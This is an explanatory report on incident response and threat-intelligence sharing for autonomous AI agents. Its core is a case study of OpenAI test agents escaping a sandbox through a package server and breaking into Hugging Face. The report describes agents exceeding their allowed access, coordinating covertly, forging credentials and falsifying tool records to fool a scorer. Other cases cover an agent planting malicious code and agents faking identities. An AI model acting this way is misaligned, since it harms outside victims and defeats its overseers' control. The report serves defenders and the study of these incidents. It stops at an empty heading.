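# Incident response plans for autonomous AI agents and threat intelligence sharing between AI companies

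## What incident response and threat intelligence are, and what agents change

Incident response is the work an organisation does when someone attacks its computer systems or the systems themselves go wrong. The organisation has to notice the problem, stop it, repair the damage and find out how it happened. An incident response plan sets out in advance who does each job and who may take drastic steps, such as switching off a service that customers depend on. Threat intelligence is organised information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, which organisations gather and often share with one another.

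Both practices developed around human attackers and software that runs fixed instructions. AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions on their own, are neither. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all admitted in the summer of 2026 that their models had got out of test environments and hacked real organisations.

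### The response cycle

The standard American guide to incident response comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that writes technical standards. NIST has published on the subject since 1991. Its current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), starts from the "event", which is anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. Most events are harmless. An event counts as a cybersecurity incident when it endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or when it breaks (or is about to break) the law or a security policy.

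The guide has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident. Lessons from each function are used to improve the others. Suppose an accounts clerk types a password into a fake login page. The company has prepared by finding out which systems the clerk's account can reach, keeping backups, and naming in a written policy the person who may lock the account. It detects the intrusion through an alert about a login from a country where it has no staff. A responder then locks the account and reads the logs to see what the intruder opened. To recover, the company restores the records the intruder altered and gives the clerk a new password. It might learn from the incident by asking all staff for a second proof of identity at login.

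The 2012 edition put learning at the end of the response. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were fairly rare then and responders usually finished within a day or two, so a separate team could take each case from start to finish. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they want staff to pass on lessons as soon as they learn them. Nelson and colleagues also involve many more people: lawyers, press officers, the owners of the affected data, outside contractors, and senior leaders who may have to decide whether to shut down a critical service. Many organisations add playbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for common kinds of incident.

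The clerk's company also gains information that other companies could use. The network address from which the intruder logged in is an indicator of compromise, an observable trace that suggests a breach. Another is a file hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Software can check for such traces automatically, but they soon become outdated because an attacker can rent a new address in minutes. Descriptions of the attacker's methods, which security staff call TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures), stay useful for longer. In this case, the methods were fake login pages aimed at accounts staff, followed by changes to payment records. Much of this information passes through ISACs (information sharing and analysis centres), membership bodies through which an industry such as banking exchanges threat intelligence. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident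 Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes sharing, which is a continuing exchange in several directions, from incident reporting, which is formal notification to a government body.

### Three roles for an agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to take actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of individual steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies give the example of a purchasing agent in their May 2026 guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. A company gives the agent access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and the agent writes to suppliers and approves purchases without a person signing off each one. The company, as the operator, runs the agent and sets its task and limits. The model only produces output, and software called the harness turns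 that output into actions and returns the results to the model. To access other systems, the agent needs an agent identity, which is the account, keys and tokens it acts under.

An agent like this can cause harm without an attacker. The six agencies describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. US agencies call serious cases of this kind control incidents. The break-ins of summer 2026 were also of this kind, including the one at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

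An agent can also be hijacked. In the agencies' purchasing scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on and so gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. Another method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in an email or web page and the agent follows it as an instruction. In both cases the log entries look legitimate because they show a trusted account taking permitted actions, so the company finds out late.

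In other cases the agent is the attacker's tool from the start. A human attacker uses an agentic offensive framework to direct agents through the stages of an intrusion. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that attackers already use AI to automate every stage, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). In August 2026 the NSA and other agencies described attackers who probed Siemens industrial controllers with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. Those attackers used AI to generate the scripts but did not have an agent run the attack.

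The distinction affects what responders do in the first hour. When the agent itself is the source, they have to look at the model, the harness and the instructions, because there is no intruder to expel. When someone has hijacked the agent, responders should treat its keys as stolen and find the planted text or bad tool before anyone restarts the agent. An attacker's agent runs on machines the victim can't access, but the victim can block it, and the company that supplies the model may be able to close the attacker's account.

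NIST's own staff have categorized AI incidents differently. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes dividing them into attacks on AI and harm from AI through misuse or malfunction. That may be enough for sorting cases, but it is too coarse for a response plan, because a criminal's misuse and an agent's own malfunction call for very different first steps. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists the AI system as a victim, a deceiver and a "force-multiplier" for an attacker or a defender. It covers only cybersecurity incidents and has no category for an agent that goes wrong unprompted.

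### Three parties who need a plan

The developer of the model, the organisation that deploys agents and the outsider whose systems an agent enters all need a plan, and they will often see the same incident differently. If an agent leaves a developer's test and enters another company's systems, the developer sees a control incident, while the company sees an intrusion by somebody unknown and may not learn for some time that an AI agent was involved.

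They also hold different evidence. A developer that hosts the agent usually has the trajectory, the ordered record of what the agent saw, wrote and did. The deployer has the logs of its own systems and controls the agent's permissions. The outsider has little beyond its own logs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this problem. They said that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the records a responder needs, so customers should write evidence and notification duties into their contracts before an incident.

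Agent incidents often reach outsiders. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and thought the real number was probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The proportion is rough because it comes from one person's tally in an opinion piece.

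### What changes when software acts by itself

Incident response gets harder at almost every step when the purchasing agent does the clerk's job, most obviously because of speed. The workshop participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Computer worms were already spreading faster than people could respond two decades ago. But unlike a worm, which repeats itself, an agent can try something else when a defender blocks its first route.

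Because agents act quickly, they also produce more data to review. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that the leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in tests. Johnson says this is because there is too much data for researchers to sift through. The detection step of incident response therefore already depends on AI.

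An agent also acts with delegated authority, meaning permissions that somebody granted it, often across many services at once. Locking a clerk's account may shut an intruder out, but an agent may hold separate keys for email, payments and cloud storage. Participants at the NIST workshop pointed out that isolating a single machine may therefore not contain an agent.

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so an investigator who replays an incident may not see the agent do anything wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may take different actions even when two prompts look identical, partly because models have built-in randomness and partly because the surrounding context has changed.

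Some actions also can't be undone. A company can restore a deleted record if it has a backup, but it can't unsend an email, and it may never get a payment back. People make irreversible mistakes too, but usually slowly enough for a colleague to notice. The six agencies recommend that operators classify an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval where an error would have serious consequences.

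Engineers can often find and patch the flaw behind a conventional break-in, but an agent incident may leave them nothing to patch. The agencies describe a failure in which several agents pass ambiguous subtasks back and forth until the system strains, accept one another's invented outputs as true, and finally pick a malicious tool. The failure arises from the way the parts connect, "not from a single bug". The operator can tighten permissions, rewrite instructions or change the model and still have no proof that the behaviour is gone.

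Experts disagree about how much these differences undermine the existing incident response cycle. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. It fears that responders who can't see how far an incident reaches will shut down much more than they need to. NIST's report on its workshop gives a similar warning that response cycles for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete". The six agencies, by contrast, say organisations should handle the security of AI systems within the frameworks they already have, because these systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks.

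The stages of the NIST incident response cycle still seem to apply to AI. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, identifies AI-specific work for every stage, such as keeping an inventory of models and prompts or replacing a misbehaving model with a safe earlier snapshot. However, responders can no longer assume that a person will have time to notice an incident and decide what to do. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction, but MeriTalk found no deadlines in the plan.

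Threat intelligence is less developed, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe it as still evolving for agents. Existing catalogues of attacks focus on weaknesses in language models, and industry reports mostly cover people misusing AI platforms, so attack methods that work only on agents may go unrecorded.

### The official guidance of 2026

Two government documents from 2026 matter most here. One is the guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on 1 May, written with the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, which in practice means mostly deployers. They advise that, until standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put resilience,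 reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That is hard to reconcile with their opening remark that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. An organisation that already uses agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks has an even greater need for a response plan.

The second document appeared on 16 October 2026: NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It grew out of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which asked NIST to work AI into existing incident response doctrine. Companies and researchers in a NIST consortium group on agent monitoring and containment commented on it, ExecutiveGov reported. The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and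 add that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. All ten are voluntary. In shortened form they are:

| Stage | Key Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity; 4. Test the monitors and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
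| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties; 9. Tell the government; 10. Inform the public |

The stages follow SP 800-61 closely, except that reporting has become a stage of its own.

The full title refers to "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", where "Super Intelligence" means artificial intelligence, not the hypothetical AI surpassing human abilities that the technology industry usually calls superintelligence. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines the new term as covering the same systems that US law already calls artificial intelligence. An "SI agent" in a federal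 document is therefore an AI agent. Agencies do not have to revise older documents, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on federal web pages in December.

In the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, lawyers predict that the Key Practices, though voluntary, will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. They also call the document the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents, but six agencies had issued guidance five months earlier. Both documents offer less to outside victims. The Key Practices cover what developers should tell victims, but not how victims should respond.

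## A worked example: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Few control incidents have such a full public record. Both companies published timelines, and two staff members from the AI safety organisation METR and the chief scientist of another, Redwood Research, read the agents' trajectories at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 trajectories in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

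The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI gave each agent a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and switched off some safeguards so the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Some of the 898 tasks may have no solution, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were among those 198.

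The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplies software packages, and Artifactory could reach the internet. The agents exploited software flaws in Artifactory, and later in Hugging Face's systems, to gain access OpenAI had not meant them to have.

### Warning signs before July

OpenAI now traces the trouble to the spring. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. It tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that was missing a file wrote a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so Artifactory became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet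 through Artifactory. That day, other agents used Hugging Face user tokens exposed online to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July break-in.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed message board activity and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy agent activity continued for another week, until it overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage late on 4 July.

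OpenAI reacted more strongly to the outage than it had to the alert. On 5 July responders found an account and scripts that the agents had planted, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt Artifactory running early the next morning. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or what it meant. They erased it only as a side effect of rebuilding the server. Two groups of OpenAI staff had already seen the board, one in May and one on 27 June, but what they knew had apparently not reached the leaders.

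The repair closed one flaw but did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were both open, and it later found that training had rewarded such workarounds. The earliest trajectories that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI says the agents first regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours later. By that afternoon they had a second message board, which worked differently from the first.

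OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### The same fortnight from both sides

For most of July, each company dealt with its own half of the incident. The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report, Wijk and colleagues, and two Hugging Face publications, *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026). A cluster here is a group of servers that a company manages as one system.

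| July (UTC) | On OpenAI's side | On Hugging Face's side |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a second message board | |
| 9 | Agents take over a customer's test application on Modal, a cloud service, and use it as a base | 02:28: first attacker action that investigators later recover |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and posts them for the others | |
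| 11 | Hundreds of agents drop other work and join the attack | 04:38: agents extract the first production secrets; 16:07: they run their first command on a production machine |
| 12 | About 01:30: many agents stop at once | Agents gain administrator access across several clusters and collect more credentials |
| 13 | Agents forge administrator credentials for OpenAI's Artifactory | Staff lock the agents out; 14:14: last recovered action |
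| 16 | | The company discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affects its data | |
| 19 | 12:03: an alert fires; 17:37: responders begin stopping ExploitGym | |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asks for their revocation | Staff reply that they have already replaced two of them |
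| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

The attack was larger than Hugging Face could have known. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the second message board. These agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recorded doubts, including one that noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Hugging Face's staff could see commands and the traces they left, but wrote on 16 July that they didn't know which model was behind the attack.

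According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the company reported that the only customer content the agents opened was a set of ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI also lists private files from CyberGym, a related evaluation, but it is unclear whether these belong to the same five datasets.

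The companies first said the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face describes the whole intrusion this way in a passage that Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring software. The agents had worked out how to compute the answers within hours of starting the board, but they expected the software to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the software ran no such check, so the intrusion was unnecessary.

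The agents kept running at OpenAI for another six days after being locked out of Hugging Face. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory credentials. Responders started shutting the evaluation down five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### Who contacted whom, and when

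Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first made contact. OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates the same enquiry to 16 July. Security Affairs' *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, citing Reuters, reports that the two companies did not speak about the breach until around 20 July.

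The versions are consistent if Reuters' sources did not count a customer's routine question. On 16 or 17 July, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim. On 20 July it learned that it was the source, because Hugging Face had already found the credentials OpenAI wanted revoked in the attacker's possession. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had just traced to its own agents.

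OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate but incomplete. The 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and three days after the public disclosure. Reuters' sources said that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything.

### Checking the numbers

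The most quoted figure is 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, gives the exact total as 17,613. The company grouped these into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. Investigators recovered them from the agents' logs on the outside sandbox that served as a base, so the total may miss other activity. It also includes actions from before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 4,914 actions, more than a quarter of the total, on 9 and 10 July. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, reported that most of the actions failed.

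Hugging Face's "two and a half days" refers to the time the agents spent inside its own infrastructure. According to the published times, they extracted the first secrets at 04:38 on 11 July and took their last recorded action at 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours later. The whole campaign, from the first action on the outside sandbox, lasted four and a half days.

OpenAI also states that the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. That period starts with the first command, at 16:07 on 11 July. The agents had already been extracting secrets for more than 11 hours when that command ran, so a defender who had caught the first leak would have had up to a day to react.

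In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. The models used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. The relay appears to be the Modal application. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's technology chief confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a customer's assets. Modal maintains that its own platform was not compromised. The four accounts do not include the Hugging Face accounts whose credentials the agents found, or a few other accounts that OpenAI's models entered during other evaluations.

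The two companies' timelines differ on one point. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recovered a command dated 04:01 on 9 July that had full control of the outside sandbox. OpenAI dates the first code execution there to 08:30 and full control to 11:34. The gap didn't affect the outcome, but it shows how hard it is to merge two companies' records even when they cooperate.

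No outsider has published a review of how OpenAI handled the incident. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and the discovery on 19 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its response. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment, and let OpenAI remove confidential details. Because there was so much data, they had to rely heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they caught those agents making errors. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that OpenAI's report contains nothing about its employees' reasoning. This omission makes it harder to learn from the case, because the best chance to stop the attack two weeks early came on 27 June,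 when OpenAI's staff advised letting the evaluation run, and OpenAI has not explained why they did.

### How Hugging Face investigated

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out real signals from its security alerts, and a combination of these signals exposed the intrusion. In a post published on a Thursday, the company wrote only that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July at the earliest, the agents had the whole weekend before they were detected. One of the company's fixes also suggests a weekend delay, since a serious alert now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

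The staff then had more than 17,000 recorded events to read. They used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence of events from the log, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because investigators have to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the filters could not distinguish this from a request by an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

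Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally expect. Running the model in-house also avoided sending the attack data, and the stolen credentials it contained, outside the company.

Five days later, it emerged that the attacking models had been running with their cyber safeguards turned off. That makes the refusals look worse, because the safeguards on commercial models had held up the defenders. Hugging Face was careful not to argue against such safeguards in general, but it advised other companies to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns responders not to assume that their tools will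 work on real attack material. Hugging Face had the hardware and expertise to change models during an incident, but many victims would not. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work, though such access only helps if it is granted before an attack.

### What worked and what was missing

**Preparation.** OpenAI had sandboxes, network limits, monitoring tools and people on call. But many of the sandboxes shared one set of Artifactory credentials, and the whole setup depended on a single service that could reach the internet. Hugging Face had AI-assisted detection and enough computing power to run its own investigation. Its weak point was permissions, since credentials taken from one compromised machine let the agents reach several clusters, and from there the company's code and messaging.

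**Detection.** OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but none of these flagged the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. OpenAI states that the monitor it now runs on its agents' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company improved the monitor with knowledge of this incident. A page also might not have stopped the agents, since staff understood much of the 27 June alert but took no action and let the agents run. Hugging Face's system detected the intrusion, but probably two days late. Weekends were a problem for both companies, as 27 June, 4 and 5 July, 11 and 12 July and 19 July all fell on one.

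**Containment.** Hugging Face contained the intrusion well once it knew about it. It revoked credentials, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and contacted Modal to have the agents shut out of the application they were using as a base. It was also lucky that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped early on 12 July, so the attack was already weakening before anyone intervened. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an unrelated process killed them. OpenAI had no quick way to halt every run of an evaluation and is now building one. It also lacked a complete list of where the research model was running. It reported that all the workloads were shut down by 23 July, then found another version of the model still in use on 29 July.

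**Investigation.** OpenAI's responders preserved the files from the agents' outside storage account before removing them, and those files led them to Hugging Face. The trajectories were less reliable than they looked because they lacked timestamps for individual actions, many had small gaps, and at least 96 contained tool records the agents had falsified while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack quickly and in detail from the outside, but it could not identify the attacker without OpenAI.

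The **restart** was OpenAI's most damaging mistake. It resumed testing on 7 July, less than three days after the outage, once it had fixed the flaw the agents had used. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company believed it had solved the problem. Its staff knew that agents had taken over an internal server, yet they ran the same evaluation again with agents that had the same tendencies. Since the incident, OpenAI has approved restarts one workload at a time, with restrictions on each.

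**Notification.** Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly three days after it locked the agents out, before it knew who was responsible. It also reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it connected the attack to its own systems, and told the public the next day, but making that connection was the slow step. Hugging Face's post of 16 July described the attack but listed no server names or accounts that other companies could have searched for in their logs. If its investigators already had the name of OpenAI's server by then, sending it to OpenAI could have exposed the source three days before the agents took over OpenAI's own cluster.

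## Deciding what counts as an incident and how serious it is

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents passing notes through a package server and had to decide whether that was an incident. They let the run continue. Staff in that position have to judge the type of event, which determines the evidence and expertise they need, and its severity, which determines how fast they must act. US agencies have since defined the incidents that agents cause by themselves, but they have not published a severity scale.

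### What the definitions require

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set to define the task or keep people in charge. An incident can happen in development, testing or everyday use. It need not affect anyone outside the organisation, and harm is not part of the definition.

**"Significant"** is the vaguest part because the agencies set no threshold for it, but it does exclude trivial events. The Coalition for Secure AI's example of "rogue agentic AI" is an agent that closes a curtain because a user said "thanks" in a chat. No operator would call out a response team for that, even though nobody instructed the agent to do it.

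**"Uninstructed"** means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the particular action. The particular action matters because the operators in the summer 2026 cases wanted their agents to hack something, but nobody had told the agents to attack real organisations. All the reported incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. An agent can also break its limits while trying to do its job. In July, during a UK AI Security Institute hacking exercise, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's open-source project. It had wrongly concluded that this would give it control of a target inside the exercise, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

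**"Explicit or implicit"** refers to the limits. A spending cap is explicit, while an implicit limit is one the operator took for granted. The summer's incidents varied in how explicit the limits were. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to keep them offline. In other tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the outside evaluator Irregular gave the agents internet access by mistake, and the British institute gave it on purpose. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reports Anthropic's comment that the British tests placed no specific restrictions on how the models should use the internet. If only explicit limits counted, an agent that invented several false identities to deceive a real programmer might have broken none.

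The drawback is that an operator can decide afterwards what it meant to forbid. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, gives the everyday example of a purchasing agent that has permission to compare offers but not to place an order. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to write the task's scope and limits into the agent's instructions, which leaves less room for dispute later.

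A **near-miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. The classification depends on whether the limits held, so a harmless event can still count as a full incident. The British institute found unsanctioned activity in 10 of 122 test runs but no evidence of real-world harm. In the open-source case, a student, Sinan Can Demir, spotted the malicious code and warned the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. That was a control incident under the agencies' definition because the agent had already acted against real people, though most people would call it a near-miss.

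The same reasoning applies to the earlier events at OpenAI. An agent's failed attempt to get online on 8 May was probably a near-miss. The agents that gained administrator rights over the package server on 26 June caused a control incident, two weeks before any agent entered Hugging Face. Eurasia Review recommends that organisations record near-misses in a common form that covers the assignment, the boundary crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects.

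### The agent as source, the system as target

US law defines a cybersecurity incident by what happens to information or a system. The agencies say that a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while an AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as in July, when OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. But a control incident need not involve a break-in. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authority.

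The two categories can overlap, because the legal definition also covers violations of security and acceptable use policies. An agent that ignores its operator's policy could arguably meet that part of the definition without attacking anything, so companies will probably file some events under both headings. The laws that require companies to report incidents have their own thresholds.

### The dispute over prompt injection

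In a footnote, the agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection or a backdoor (hidden behaviour deliberately built into a model). Because an attacker supplied the instruction, the agencies do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review reduce the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

Ariel Parnes, the Mitiga co-founder who counted the summer's incidents, objects in TechRadar that the definition does not cover deployers and victims. His objection has some merit. A company's agent may read emails and invoices from strangers all day, so its operator has good reason to worry about hijacking. The distinction is even less useful to an outsider, who can see that an agent has entered a server but not whether anybody told it to.

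The best reason to keep the categories separate is that they need different fixes. Eurasia Review argues that different causes may need different investigations even when the visible results look alike. Separate records also help a developer notice faults in its own training, such as OpenAI's rewarding of workarounds, which would be harder to spot among hijackings. Hijackings already have a category, because an attacker who takes over an agent usually causes a cybersecurity incident. Parnes therefore has a stronger case against the guidance as a whole than against the definition, because widening the definition would not give victims a procedure to follow.

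The definition still fits some cases badly. SC Media reports that the British institute's agent also posted hidden text on a second project to try to manipulate the developer's coding agent. Had this worked, the institute would have had a control incident, but the developer would not have had one if another AI agent counts as an "adversarial source", which the definition leaves unclear. The definition also does not cover instructions from someone who is neither the operator nor an adversary. If a genuine supplier writes "overdue, please pay today" on an invoice and an agent obeys against its rules, the payment is uninstructed under a literal reading.

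### How other definitions divide the field

Other bodies draw the lines differently, mostly because they start from the damage or the attack instead of the operator's limits.

| Source | What makes an event an incident | Hijacked agent | Agent acting uninstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | An uninstructed action breaks the operator's limits | Outside the definition | Control incident |
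| Raunak and Cihon, NIST workshop | Somebody attacks an AI system, or its use or failure causes harm | "AI under attack" | "Misuse or malfunction", if it causes harm |
| Coalition for Secure AI | A security failure in one of five areas, such as data or deployment | Deployment incident | Deployment incident |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Behaviour strays unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards, beyond tolerable risk | AI incident | AI incident |

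The Coalition's grouping shows a responder where in the system to look, but it puts attacked agents and misbehaving ones in the same category. The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, also lists prompt injection alongside "rogue agent deployment". In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, described to the NIST workshop a simpler split between unintentional AI incidents, such as unauthorised decisions, and intentional ones, such as backdoors.

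Raunak and Cihon's requirement of harm would exclude cases where someone stopped an agent before it caused harm. NIST may be moving away from that requirement, since its plan for updating its guidance, as MeriTalk describes it, covers unintended actions that "may cause harm".

The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, has the widest definition of an incident. It notes that staff often detect an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and learn only from later analysis that an AI system caused it. So a responder usually can't apply the American test in the first hour, because that test depends on knowing who, if anyone, instructed the agent. But counts under the Japanese definition are hard to compare, because each organisation tolerates different risks. A plan could use a definition this broad to decide when to open a case, record the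 cause as "unknown", and apply the American categories once investigators know the cause. In the Coalition's sample chart of duties, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident, and AI engineers do the work behind that decision.

### A severity scale

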